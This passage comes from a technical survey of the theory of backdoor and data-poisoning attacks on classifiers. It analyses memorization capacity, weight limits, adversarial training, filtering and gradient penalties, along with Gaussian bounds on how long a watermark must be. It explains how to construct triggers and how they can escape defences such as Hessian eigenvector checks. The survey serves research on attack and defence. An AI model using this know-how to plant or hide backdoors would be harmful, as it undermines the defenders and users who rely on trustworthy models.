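The proof first shows that X has probability zero. If X had probability 0.25, for example, both error levels could be set just below 0.2. The learned classifier would then give the target label to more than 80% of X, which is more than 20% of all ordinary inputs. That label is wrong on X, so the clean error would exceed its allowed level. This step assumes that watermarked inputs spread over X in the same proportions as ordinary ones. The learned classifier gives X the target label while h* gives it the opposite label, so H can label X both ways. Since X also has probability zero, it is memorizable, which contradicts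 a capacity of 0.

The argument rules out only attacks whose error can become arbitrarily small, so an attack that usually works may still be possible. Suppose a linear filter has an unused feature, and the attacker's software sets it on 95% of spam. The watermarked set then includes the unmarked 5%, which is ordinary spam, so the class cannot memorize the set. But if 50 of 1,000 poisoned messages are unmarked, a backdoored filter makes at most 50 training errors, while h* makes 1,000. The filter that ERM returns therefore also makes at most 50 errors, so it accepts at least 900 of the 950 marked messages in the training set.

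The last step of the proof also has a gap. Success at every error level gives a classifier for each level, but not necessarily a single classifier that gives the target label to all of X. The linear attack with an unused direction shows that this difference matters. Let the data be points (z, 0) in the plane, where z has a standard normal distribution and the true label is the sign of z. The watermark adds (0, 1), and the target label is +.

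A linear classifier with weights (a, c) agrees with h* on the data only if a is positive. It gives the watermarked point (z, 1) the score az + c, which is negative whenever z is below −c/a. Since z can be any negative number, no choice of c gives every watermarked point the target label. The same holds for any other additive watermark that preserves the labels, so the capacity is 0. Theorem 10 would then imply that no attack exists.

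Yet Corollary 4 proves that this attack succeeds. Any finite set of poisoned examples has a lowest value of z, and a large enough c puts even that example on the positive side. To fool 95% of watermarked negatives, c/a must be at least 1.96. Fitting a single poisoned example with z below −1.96 requires such a ratio, and the chance that 90 poisoned examples include at least one is above 99%. Bounded data would remove the conflict, and Manoj and Blum do assume a bounded radius when they calculate the capacity of d − s. Manoj restates Theorem 10 in his thesis with the same proof.

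The attacker needs a weaker condition than memorization. For each finite training set, H must contain a classifier that fits it, but the classifier can differ from set to set. This is the second condition of Problem 2, and the rest of the argument follows from the PAC bound. A capacity of 0 is therefore a reason to suspect that no attack exists, but the proof must also rule out cases that fall short of memorization and still meet this weaker condition.

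### Data that fill a convex body

Manoj and Blum give one natural case in which the capacity is 0. H is the class of linear classifiers through the origin. The data fill a convex body, a solid region that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Every small ball inside the region has positive probability, and the true boundary cuts the region in two. The data exclude points exactly on this boundary.

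Suppose some classifier ĥ in H agrees with h* with probability 1 but gives the label − to a nonempty set Y on the true positive side. The proof has two steps.

1. The classifier ĥ is right on a set K′ that contains all the probability on the positive side. Its own positive region is convex, so ĥ is also right on the convex hull of K′, which consists of all weighted averages of points in K′. This hull contains every interior point of the positive side. If it missed one, a plane through that point would have all of K′ on one side. On the other side would be half of a small ball, which has positive probability, although K′ already contains all of it. So ĥ is right at every interior point, and Y must lie on the outer edge of the body.

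2. Draw a segment from a point of Y to an interior point on the negative side. Since ĥ gives − at both ends and a linear classifier changes sign at most once along a line, it gives − along the whole segment. But the segment starts strictly on the positive side, so its first stretch consists of interior points where ĥ gives +, by step 1. This is a contradiction.

The same argument works for mistakes on the negative side. The second step relies on excluding boundary points, because a segment starting on the true boundary might have no positive stretch.

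In this case, an attack is still impossible despite the gap in Theorem 10. A classifier with a very small clean error must have a boundary very close to the true one. Each watermarked input lies at some positive distance from the true boundary, so it is on the correct side once the learned boundary is close enough. The attack's success rate therefore approaches zero as the clean error does.

At a fixed level of accuracy, though, an attacker can still succeed. Suppose the data are uniform on a disc centered at the origin and the true boundary is the vertical axis. The watermark moves every positive input to a single point on the positive side, at an angle of 1° from the boundary, and the attacker labels that point negative. To fit this label, the learner must turn its boundary by just over 1°, which misclassifies two thin wedges containing about 0.56% of the data. With 10,000 clean examples,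 that is about 56 errors. Once the attacker adds clearly more than 56 poisoned examples, ERM chooses the turned boundary. All watermarked inputs then receive the wrong label, while clean accuracy stays near 99.4%. With a million clean examples, the attacker needs more than about 5,600 poisoned ones, so the poison fraction matters here, unlike in Theorem 3.

### Spare sign changes on an interval

The capacity can be positive even if the data cover every part of the input space. Let inputs be uniform on the interval [0, 1], and let H_d be the functions that switch between + and − at most d times. If the true function has s switches, Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is at least ⌊(d − s)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Flipping the label of a single point inside an interval of constant label adds two switches, one just before the point and one just after, so the d − s spare switches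 allow ⌊(d − s)/2⌋ flips. These flips don't affect accuracy on the data distribution, because a single point has probability zero.

Manoj and Blum don't specify a watermark, but one is easy to construct. Suppose the true label is − below 0.5 and + from 0.5 upwards, which takes one switch, and the learner allows three. The watermark sends every input labelled + to 0.75, which is also labelled +, so it preserves labels. The attacker adds one poisoned example, the point 0.75 labelled −.

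The learner can fit all the training data with a classifier that switches labels at 0.5 and flips the label at 0.75 alone. ERM may choose another classifier, but any classifier without training errors must label 0.75 as −. Every watermarked input is 0.75, so a single poisoned example gives the attack a 100% success rate.

The flip usually affects some clean inputs too. ERM can label the whole gap between the clean examples on either side of 0.75 as −, and it can place the first switch anywhere in the gap around 0.5. With 1,000 clean examples, each gap is about 0.002 wide on average, so the average clean error is at most about 0.4%. If the learner allows only two switches, it can't fit the poisoned example without mislabeling many clean ones on one side of 0.75. It makes one training error instead, and the attack fails.

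This case also shows the gap in Theorem 10. Suppose that H contained only functions whose pieces all have positive length. No classifier in H could then flip the label of 0.75 alone, so H could not memorize this watermarked set. The attack would still succeed, because a finite clean sample almost surely leaves an interval around 0.75 empty, and a short enough negative piece fits inside that interval.

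#### A watermark that overwrites the input

This patch function is hardly a watermark, since it replaces every input with the same value. In the spam example, the attacker would replace every advertisement with one fixed piece of spam and train the filter to accept it. That is much less useful than a mark that gets any advertisement through, but it satisfies the definition, which requires a patch function to preserve the label but doesn't require it to preserve the content.

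A less destructive watermark can't achieve an exact flip here. Two functions with finitely many switches disagree on a finite number of intervals. If the disagreement has probability zero, each of those intervals is a single point. So every set that H_d can memorize on top of h* is finite, and a watermark that produces such a set has to map infinitely many inputs to finitely many values. The linear attack keeps the original input recoverable, since subtracting η from x + η gives x.

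### Small but nonzero variance

The definition of capacity treats a very improbable set the same as a common one. This is a problem for measured data, in which a feature that should be constant often varies slightly. In the four-point example from the linear attack, the third coordinate is always zero. If it instead has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001, a classifier that puts any weight on it will mislabel clean inputs with positive probability. A classifier that agrees with h* with probability 1 must therefore give the coordinate no weight, so it can't respond to a watermark there. The class can no longer memorize the watermarked set.

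The backdoored classifier with weights (1, 0, 8) still works almost perfectly. It mislabels a clean point only if the third coordinate is at least 0.125 away from zero, which is 125 standard deviations and has a probability below 1 in 10^3000. In practice the attack is as effective as before, although the exact capacity for this watermark has dropped to 0.

Other definitions allow small errors. Peinemann and colleagues define success at a fixed failure probability, so some watermarked inputs may keep their correct label. Their analysis covers both directions the clean data use and unused ones. Their attack uses a single poisoned example. If it lies in an unused direction, the resulting model behaves on clean inputs exactly like one trained without the poison. Otherwise, they bound the poison's effect on the ordinary task.

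*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) lets a backdoored function differ from the original on a fraction ε of inputs. The attacker changes the function directly and must make it wrong on an input drawn at random from D. The defender sees one input and must tell whether it activates a backdoor. A defender with unlimited computing time can do this with near certainty only if ε is small compared with 1/VC(H).

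The idea behind this threshold also shows that exact capacity misses attacks that slightly lower accuracy. If the class can label a set of VC(H) points in every possible way and each point is equally likely, the attacker can change the label of one point and leave the rest alone. This lowers accuracy by 1/VC(H), or 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 points. The memorization capacity on these points is still 0, because each has positive probability.

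## Learners that limit or test their fit

The attacks described so far rely on a learner that accepts any classifier that makes no training errors, however large its weights. Manoj and Blum point out that a learner with some prior knowledge of the problem may detect the attack. They analyze one learner that limits the classifier's weights and another that tests the classifier on watermarked inputs.

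### A limit on the weights

Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by 0.01 leaves every label unchanged, so a limit on the weights doesn't restrict how it can label points unless the learner also requires a minimum score. In Theorem 6, the learner requires a *functional margin* of 1, meaning that y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example x with label y. It also requires the weight vector w to have length at most 1/γ, where γ is the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the clean data. A point's score is its distance from the boundary times ‖w‖, so a point at distance γ reaches a score of 1 only if ‖w‖ is at least 1/γ. With any lower limit, no linear classifier could meet the margin requirement even on the clean data.

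Suppose the target label is + and w meets the demand both for a negative input x and for its watermarked version x + η, which the attacker has labeled +. Then

⟨w, x⟩ ≤ −1 and ⟨w, x + η⟩ ≥ 1, so ⟨w, η⟩ ≥ 2.

Fitting both points requires ⟨w, η⟩ ≥ 2. Since ⟨w, η⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖η‖ ≤ ‖η‖/γ, the watermark η must have length at least 2γ. If it is shorter, no permitted w fits both points, so the training loss, which counts the points that w doesn't fit, can't be zero.

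The training set usually doesn't contain both the clean and watermarked versions of an input, because the attacker draws inputs separately from the learner. Manoj and Blum therefore use a generalization bound. If w meets the requirement on the whole training set, it also does so on most new clean inputs and most new watermarked ones, and hence on both versions of some negative input. For fixed error levels, the bound requires clean and poisoned samples of order R²/γ² + log(1/δ), where R is the length of the longest input, regardless of the number of dimensions. The bound they cite is for losses that change gradually with the score, but their loss jumps at a score of 1. Allowing new inputs to score slightly below 1 repairs the proof. The minimum watermark length then falls slightly below 2γ, but the theorem still holds because it covers only watermarks of length at most γ.

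In the four-point example from the linear attack, γ is 1 and the watermark (0, 0, 0.5) has length 0.5. Let the weights be w = (a, b, c). The clean point (−1, 0, 0) requires a ≥ 1. Its watermarked version requires −a + 0.5c ≥ 1, so c must be at least 4. But the length of w can be at most 1, so a ≥ 1 forces c to be 0.

The same thing happens with any watermark perpendicular to the data. Fitting the clean data takes a weight vector of length 1/γ within the data subspace, which leaves no length for a component in the unused directions. Once the clean sample contains the points that determine the margin, even a very long perpendicular watermark fails, so a length of 2γ, though necessary for the attack, is not sufficient.

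This protection depends on knowing γ. In the example, the shortest weight vector that fits all the clean and poisoned points with functional margin 1 is (1, 0, 6), whose length is about 6.1. A learner with a limit of 7 would accept this vector, which contains the backdoor. A learner that has no limit and returns the shortest weight vector that fits, such as a hard-margin support vector machine, would return the same vector. Its classifier makes no training errors, so Theorem 3 applies to it.

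Theorem 6 also leaves open what the learner should do when the fit fails. The true labeler disagrees with the training labels only on the poisoned examples, so the lowest possible loss is at most the poison fraction. If that fraction is 0.5%, a few accidental labeling mistakes could produce the same loss.

In practice, learners more often penalize large weights than forbid them, and a penalty may help the attacker. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) study ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. Their inputs are random vectors, and the labels are unrelated to them. The attacker adds η to a fraction ρ of the training examples and flips their labels to +1. When ρ is around 1% and the ratio of dimensions to examples is similar to that of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a larger λ tends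 to make the attack more successful. This is probably because the penalty shrinks all the weights together, while only the sign of the score matters.

The poison fraction also matters in this model, unlike in Theorem 3. With almost no penalty and fewer dimensions than examples, the average score of a watermarked input is 2‖η‖²ρ/(1 + ‖η‖²ρ). The regression can't fit the labels perfectly, so the clean examples dilute the effect of the poisoned ones.

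### Testing the classifier on watermarked inputs

Manoj and Blum's other learner knows which watermarks are possible and looks for a classifier that none of them can fool. It minimizes the *robust loss*, the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong under the worst permitted watermark:

L(ĥ, S) = average over (x, y) in S of the maximum over permitted patch functions of 1[ĥ(patch(x)) ≠ y].

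The bracket equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Minimizing the robust loss is called *adversarial training*. The permitted functions include the identity, so the robust loss is never below the ordinary error. In Theorem 14, the learner minimizes the robust loss, keeps the classifier if the loss is at most 2ε, and otherwise rejects the training set as corrupted.

The four-point example shows why this works. Suppose the permitted watermarks are all shifts shorter than 1. The clean point (−1, 0, 0) is labeled −, and the poisoned point (−1, 0, 0.5), which is a permitted watermarked version of it, is labeled +. A classifier that labels the poisoned point + is not robust at the clean point, and one that labels it − gets the poisoned example wrong. So no classifier has zero robust loss, although several have zero ordinary error.

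Manoj and Blum prove the general result by contradiction, but a direct argument also works. The true labeler h* has no robust loss on clean examples, because permitted watermarks preserve the true label. It errs only on poisoned examples, so the minimum robust loss is at most the poison fraction ρ. If the learner rejects the data, ρ must exceed 2ε. If it accepts, the classifier's robust loss on the clean part is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With enough clean data, the classifier is about as robust on new inputs, so a small amount of undetected poison does little harm.

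With more poison, the loss has to rise. Suppose a classifier gives the target label to a share q of watermarked inputs from outside the target class, and let p be the share of clean data outside that class. Apart from sampling error, its robust loss is at least

(1 − ρ) · p · q + ρ · (1 − q),

which is never below the smaller of ρ and (1 − ρ)p. With balanced classes and 10% poison, the minimum is about 10%. Detection therefore depends on the poison fraction, whereas the attack on ERM depended on the poison count.

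The guarantee has several requirements:

- The learner must know the family of possible watermarks, and all of them must preserve the true label, as shifts shorter than the margin do. The test doesn't cover watermarks outside the family, and if the family includes label-changing ones, h* itself fails.
- To detect the attack, the learner needs enough poisoned examples to push the loss above its tolerance.
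- The robust loss must have finite VC dimension, and the clean sample must be of order (1/ε²)(VC + log(1/δ)), where VC is that dimension. It can be infinite even if the VC dimension of H is finite. For linear classifiers in d dimensions and shifts from a closed, convex, symmetric set, it is at most d + 1.
- The learner must be able to minimize the robust loss, which may be computationally intractable.

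### Removing the poison

A learner can still make some use of a rejected training set if it can find and delete the poisoned examples. This task is called *backdoor filtering*. *Robust generalization* is the task of learning a classifier with low robust loss on new inputs. Manoj and Blum show that an algorithm for either task yields one for the other, within limits on the poison fraction.

Theorem 17 shows how filtering the training set can lead to a robust classifier when the poison fraction is at most 1/3. The filter must keep at least a fraction 1 − ε of the clean examples, and some classifier must fit the filtered set with robust loss of order ε. Minimizing the robust loss on that set then gives a classifier that is robust on new inputs.

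Theorem 18 goes the other way, for a poison fraction of at most 1/6. If adversarial training on the full set already gives a low loss, the filter deletes nothing. Otherwise it works as follows:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Run the robust learning algorithm on each half.
3. Use each classifier to label the other half, and delete every example where its label differs from the given one.

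A robust classifier still labels marked spam as spam. Its output differs from the attacker's label, "not spam", so the filter deletes the message from the training set. Its output rarely differs from the label of a clean message. With 60,000 examples, 10,000 of them poisoned, and ε = 1%, the proof shows that, with high probability, at most 600 poisoned examples survive and at most 1,200 clean ones are lost.

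The robust learning algorithm must tolerate a poison fraction of 2ρ because the random split may put more poison in one half than in the other. Manoj and Blum regard this factor of 2 as a limitation of their analysis.

Each theorem assumes an algorithm and does not show how to construct it. The equivalence is about the data each task needs, and it extends to computing time only if the learner can minimize the robust loss efficiently. Manoj and Blum leave open which problems allow both efficient filtering and efficient adversarial training.

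### Adversarial training on handwritten digits

Manoj and Blum tried the test from Theorem 14 on MNIST, which has about 60,000 training images. The attacker drew a faint "X" in the top left corner of images, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and labeled them as a chosen digit. Manoj and Blum tested all ten digits as targets, with poison fractions of 0, 5, 15, 20 and 30%. For each combination, they trained a small convolutional network twice, once in the ordinary way and once adversarially, with two passes over the data each time.

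The adversarial version trained on images altered to mislead the network, again by at most 0.3 per pixel. The learner used this bound but not the shape of the watermark. Calculating the true worst case is impractical, so a search of 40 small steps approximated it. The robust training loss was estimated on 5,000 random training images.

With ordinary training, the attack succeeded on essentially every watermarked test image at every poison fraction above zero, while the error on clean test images stayed at 1–2%. The table gives the adversarial training results as ranges over the ten target digits.

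| Poison fraction | Robust training loss | Robust test loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07–0.09 | 0.08–0.09 | 0–1% |
| 5% | 0.12–0.14 | 0.08–0.10 | 0–1% |
| 15% | 0.23–0.25 | 0.10–0.12 | 0–1% |
| 20% | 0.27–0.32 | 0.10–0.13 | 0–2% |
| 30% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.13–0.20 | 3–6% |

The robust training loss is roughly the clean value of 0.08 plus the poison fraction, as expected from the argument above for a learner that does not fit the poisoned examples. The robust test loss rises much less, so adversarial training largely prevented the backdoor in these trials, even where the training loss was high enough that the learner would have rejected the data.

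The warning is harder to recognize at low poison fractions. A loss of 0.13 is suspicious only to someone who knows that clean data would give about 0.08. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because a network can become reasonably robust on its clean version. On data where it can't, the loss would be high even without poison. The robust loss of an ordinarily trained network doesn't reveal the poison either, since it was 1.00 with and without it.

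### Penalizing sensitivity to the input

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies a penalty that, unlike adversarial training, doesn't need a family of watermarks to train against. The penalty adds κ/2 times the average of ‖∇ₓL‖² to the training loss, where ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss L changes with the input. The two methods are related because the worst input shift of small length r raises the loss by about r‖∇ₓL‖.

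Granziol's theory uses kernel ridge regression as a model of very wide neural networks. The score of an input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training examples. The similarity of two inputs at distance r is exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), so inputs much closer together than the length scale ℓ count as nearly identical. The attacker adds m poisoned examples, all very close to one point ζ, with the label +1. Granziol assumes that clean examples have a negligible effect there. A watermarked test input at distance r from ζ then has its score raised by

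Δf = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)) · m/(nλ + m).

With nλ = 10, 90 poisoned examples raise the score of a very close input by 0.9. If λ stays fixed as the training set grows, the number of poisoned examples, m, has to grow in proportion.

The assumption about clean examples is restrictive. Δf is always below 1, so adding it to a clean score of −1 can't make the score positive. The formula describes a successful attack only where the clean score is near zero, for example when the watermark moves inputs far from the clean data.

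#### When the curvature hides the watermark

Granziol and Flynn had proposed to look for backdoors in the *input Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. A watermark is a small change with a large effect on the loss, so its direction should stand out as an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue. In the kernel model, the part of the Hessian that Granziol analyzes has the eigenvalue

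(r²/ℓ⁴) · (Δf)².

The eigenvalue vanishes as r shrinks, even though the attack works best when r is small. This is because the poison creates a peak in the score around ζ, and the slope is zero at the top. If ℓ = 1 and r = 0.1, the similarity is 0.995 but the eigenvalue is only 1% of (Δf)². A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it has no such peak and the watermark can't be hidden this way.

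The formula leaves out the Hessian's other term, which depends on the difference between the score and the label. If the defender uses the true label, this term isn't zero at the hilltop. It is the same in every direction, so no single direction stands out, but a test of the total curvature might still detect it. The result therefore applies to only one kind of test, while cryptographic backdoors are designed to defeat every efficient test.

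It's also unclear how well the model describes real networks. Two photographs with the same watermark are usually far apart as images, so Granziol argues that they are close in the network's internal features. He trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 1% poison. In feature space, the average of each of the other nine classes was 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class without the watermark and 1.1 to 1.8 units from it with the watermark. But he measured these distances after the network had learned the backdoor. Clean images of the target class also lie near the watermarked images, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that clean examples have little effect there.

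#### What the penalty does

In the kernel model, the penalty reduces the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how closely the model can follow its training labels. Granziol calls the resulting trade-off between safety and accuracy unavoidable, although following the training labels less closely doesn't always lower accuracy on new data.

His theoretical argument that the penalty weakens backdoors has gaps. One theorem states that the model's sensitivity in any direction never increases during training. Taken literally, this means a model that starts with a constant output could never learn anything, because its sensitivity starts at zero. The proof includes the effect of the penalty but not the effect of the data.

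Another argument treats the penalty as an increase in ℓ. With a larger ℓ, inputs will more often be much closer than ℓ to the poison, but the argument concludes the opposite. A larger ℓ could still weaken the attack by bringing watermarked inputs within range of correctly labeled clean ones, but the model assumes that the clean ones have no influence. For linear models, Granziol shows that the penalty amounts to a larger λ in ridge regression, which Granziol and Flynn found can help the attacker.

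#### Results on MNIST and CIFAR

Granziol trained a linear regression on MNIST with a small square as the watermark. With 10% poison, a formula that adds the watermark as one extra feature predicted the change in the weights almost exactly. As the poison fraction rose, attack success slowly increased and clean accuracy slowly fell.

He trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, poisoning images with an L-shaped watermark. In the main trials, the attacker controlled the training code and chose new images to poison in each pass over the data. The attack worked even at some poison fractions too low for the watermark to appear in the top eigenvector. By contrast, an almost invisible warping of the whole image left a visible grid pattern in that eigenvector even with 0.1% poison. The attack did slightly worse when the attacker had to fix the poisoned images in advance. The watermark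 sometimes moved to a lower eigenvector, so checking only the top one could miss it.

A stronger penalty reduced both attack success and clean accuracy. It worked best with data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images). The table shows results with augmentation and 2% poison.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
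|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

Granziol says the combination produces the first known networks immune to data poisoning. The strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack after 90 passes, but after 450 passes the attack succeeded 71% of the time. Longer training improved the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to the attack only slightly, if at all. At about 79% accuracy, attack success was almost the same after 90 passes with κ = 30,000 as after 450 with κ = 100,000. At about 82% attack success, the longer training raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

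## Constructions for particular data distributions and networks

Measured data rarely have an exactly unused direction, so several papers model the clean data with a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian. They then calculate how long a watermark must be for a learner to tell watermarked inputs from clean ones. This depends on the watermark's length relative to the spread of the data in the same direction.

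### A watermark along the narrow axis

In this example, spam messages are points in the plane with a Gaussian distribution centered at the origin. The two coordinates are independent, with standard deviation 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. Personal mail lies so far to the left that it can be ignored. The attacker adds a vector η of length 4 to a fraction ρ of the spam and labels those messages "not spam".

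Suppose the learner has so much data that it knows the poisoned distribution exactly, and gives every point its more likely label. Measure positions along η in standard deviations, and let Δ be the length of η in the same unit. At position x, the ratio of watermarked to clean spam is

ρ/(1 − ρ) · exp(Δx − Δ²/2).

The learner accepts a point if this ratio is above 1, which means that x is above Δ/2 + L/Δ, where L = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ). Watermarked spam has its center at Δ, so the attack success rate is

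Φ(Δ/2 − L/Δ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A vertical watermark has Δ = 4 and a horizontal one has Δ = 4/3.

| Poison fraction ρ | Success rate, vertical watermark | Success rate, horizontal watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 16% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 0.0003% |

The horizontal watermark leaves most marked spam in places where ordinary spam is much more common, so the learner still classifies it as spam. The vertical watermark moves marked spam to places that ordinary spam seldom reaches. It also has little effect on the filter's accuracy on clean spam, about 0.5% of which gets through at a poison fraction of 10%, and less at lower fractions.

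More data can't raise any of these success rates, because the learner is already given the distribution. The standard deviation is zero in an exactly unused direction, so Δ is infinite and the success rate is 100% at every poison fraction.

### Success as a ratio of risks

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, prove bounds for any watermark that adds a fixed vector η. Their learner estimates the probability that an input has label 1, and the target label is 0. The attacker poisons each training example with probability ρ by adding η to the input and setting the label to 0. This is a dirty-label attack, although poisoned examples from class 0 keep their correct label.

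The *risk* of a model is the average loss, such as the squared difference, between its estimated probability and the correct one. On watermarked inputs, 0 counts as the correct probability. Under the paper's definition, an attack succeeds if, for some constant C and all large enough training sets, the poisoned model's risks on clean and on watermarked inputs are both at most C times the risk of a model trained on clean data.

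Peinemann and colleagues object that C may be so large that the definition puts no meaningful bound on the risk for watermarked inputs. This matters most when the clean risk does not shrink to zero. Suppose the true boundary is curved and a linear learner's clean risk settles at 0.1. A squared difference of probabilities is never above 1, so the ratio of watermarked risk to clean risk is never above 10. With C = 10, every attack counts as a success, including one that changes no labels.

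If the clean risk does shrink to zero, the definition is very demanding. The vertical watermark in the example above fails it at every poison fraction. With 10% poison, more data would drive a clean model's risk towards zero, but the poisoned filter would still catch 7% of marked spam.

#### The bounds

Let r be the poisoned model's risk on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Let h be the probability that an input lies more than ‖η‖/4 from the mean of its class, measured along η, for whichever class makes this larger. For squared loss, the upper bounds of Wang and colleagues become

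- risk on clean inputs ≤ (r + 2h)/(1 − ρ),
- risk on watermarked inputs ≤ (r + 2h)/ρ.

The term with r covers the learner's ordinary error, which shrinks as the training set grows. The term with h covers the overlap between clean and watermarked inputs, where no model can classify both correctly. This term doesn't shrink with more data, and a companion lower bound shows that some such error is unavoidable. The bounds apply only if ‖η‖ is at least four times the component along η of m₁ − m₀, the difference between the class means.

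At a 10% poisoning rate, the watermark must be about 12 standard deviations long to bring 2h/ρ below 5%. But in the two-dimensional example, 4.3 standard deviations are enough for a 95% success rate. The bounds are therefore more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting a particular attack's success.

The bound for clean inputs also overstates the harm from a small poison fraction. Poisoned data are only a share ρ of the mixture, so they change the ideal prediction on clean inputs by at most ρ/(1 − ρ) on average, whatever the watermark. For one poisoned example among n, this is of order 1/n, and Peinemann and colleagues prove a bound of that order that also covers regression and deep networks. For an ideal learner, lowering ρ can therefore hurt the attack's success but not the predictions on clean inputs.

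#### Direction and length for Gaussian data

For Gaussian data, Wang and colleagues conclude that the best watermark η of a given length points along the axis with the lowest variance, σ². They prove that if the clean risk falls in proportion to n^(−γ) and the poison fraction is fixed, the attack succeeds when ‖η‖² is at least 32γσ² ln n and fails when it is below 2γσ² ln n.

With σ = 1, γ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the two lengths are far apart, at 12.1 and 3.0. For squared loss, a direct calculation closes this gap to leading order, provided that the class means don't differ along η. The unavoidable error comes mainly from points halfway between clean and watermarked inputs, where the density is proportional to exp(−‖η‖²/(8σ²)). This matches n^(−γ) when ‖η‖² is about 8γσ² ln n, which gives a length of 6.1. The required length grows slowly with n, reaching 8.6 for 100 million examples.

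The claim about direction also needs a condition on the class means. The proof shows that the narrow axis gives the best bounds, not necessarily the lowest risks, and the theorem drops the earlier condition on m₁ − m₀. Suppose the narrow axis is vertical, class 0 is centered at (0, 0) and class 1 is centered at (0, 4). The watermark (0, 4) moves class 0 onto class 1, so with 10% poison the learner gives most of those watermarked inputs the label 1 instead of the target label. The opposite watermark, (0, −4), moves class 1 onto class 0. That attack works well by the definition above, even though the watermark changes the true label, because the framework of Wang and colleagues doesn't rule out such watermarks.

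#### What the theorems assume about the learner

If the data have no variance along some direction, h is zero for a watermark in that direction, and Wang and colleagues prove that the watermark succeeds at any length. This is again the case of an exactly unused direction, but instead of ERM they assume that the risk falls at the same rate whether the learner trains on clean or poisoned data.

For a short watermark, that rate may apply only when the training set is very large. A *kernel smoother* estimates an input's label by averaging the labels of nearby training examples, so it can't detect differences much smaller than its averaging radius. For n training examples that vary in two directions, the usual radius is of order n^(−1/4), or about 0.1 for 10,000 examples. If the watermark has length 0.01 in an unused third direction, the learner would need around 100 million examples for the radius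 to shrink to that length. ERM over linear classifiers avoids this problem because its weights can be arbitrarily large.

#### Experiments with kernel smoothing and image classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on two Gaussian classes centered at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with variance 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. They trained a kernel smoother on 100 examples with a poison fraction of 20%, using watermarks of length 1, 3 or 5 in one of five directions. Over 20 repetitions, longer watermarks gave lower error on both clean and watermarked inputs, and the vertical direction gave the lowest error on watermarked inputs.

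The vertical axis in this experiment has the lowest variance and is also perpendicular to the class difference. Either property could explain the result. An experiment with the class difference along the lowest-variance axis would have distinguished between the two explanations.

They also trained image classifiers with a square patch in the corner as the watermark and varied the patch's brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST with a pixel value of 3, the network classified 89% of clean images correctly and gave 91% of watermarked images the target label. With a value of 30, both figures were 99%. On CIFAR-10, increasing the value from 15 to 30 raised clean accuracy from 90% to 93% and attack success from 87% to 99%. The rise in clean accuracy fits the theory, because a faint patch leaves mislabeled images close to clean ones.

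The evidence from images is weaker for direction. Three newer attacks, one of which warps the whole image, changed the low-variance dimensions of CIFAR-10 images by more standard deviations than the square patch did. The attacks therefore have the property recommended in the theory, but this doesn't show that they work because of it.

### Distance in place of numbers

In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose a similar idea about predictions. They hypothesize that, in an effective attack, adding the poisoned data barely changes the predictions for the original data, provided that the poisoned data lie far from it. They base this on a theoretical study of kernel-based learners and support it with experiments on image benchmarks. According to Peinemann and colleagues, the main theorem shows that, for kernel smoothing on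 Gaussian data, a strong enough watermark makes up for a small poison fraction as the training set grows without limit, with no harm to the ordinary task and no error on watermarked inputs.

A simplified case shows why distance can replace numbers. Let n clean examples with label 1 lie close together, and let m poisoned examples with label 0 lie close together at distance D from them. The smoother weights an example at distance r by exp(−r²/(2b²)), where b is its averaging radius. For a watermarked input, the clean examples have a total weight of n · exp(−D²/(2b²)) and the poisoned ones a total weight of m. The poisoned examples win if

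D > b · √(2 ln(n/m)).

D must be above 3.7b with one poisoned example per thousand clean ones, and above 5.3b with one per million. In the first case, at a distance of 3.7b, the poisoned examples make up only about a millionth of the total weight for a clean input, so predictions on clean inputs hardly change, as the hypothesis requires.

The offset works because the smoother divides by the total weight of nearby examples, and few clean examples are near the watermarked input. Kernel ridge regression does not do this division, and in Granziol's model a fixed number of poisoned examples cannot remain effective as the training set grows, however far they are from the clean data.

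Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed with a poison fraction that shrinks to zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on the data distribution and the learning algorithm. Peinemann and colleagues answer that a single poisoned example can be enough for linear models and ReLU networks. For the ideal learner in the two-dimensional example, the success rate is at least 50% if Δ is at least √(2L), so a watermark of 5.3 standard deviations is enough even when only one message per million is poisoned. But that learner knows the distribution exactly, while a real one has to infer the poisoned cluster from its training examples, and the attacker can't determine how many examples that takes from a limit as n grows.

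### Less flexible learners need longer watermarks

Unlike a kernel smoother, a linear model can't change its prediction in one region without changing it elsewhere. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how much this limitation hinders the attacker. They assume two Gaussian classes with the same covariance and means μ and −μ. The attacker shifts a fraction ρ of the positive class by a watermark and labels it negative, so the attack is dirty-label. The learner minimizes the average squared error over the whole poisoned distribution.

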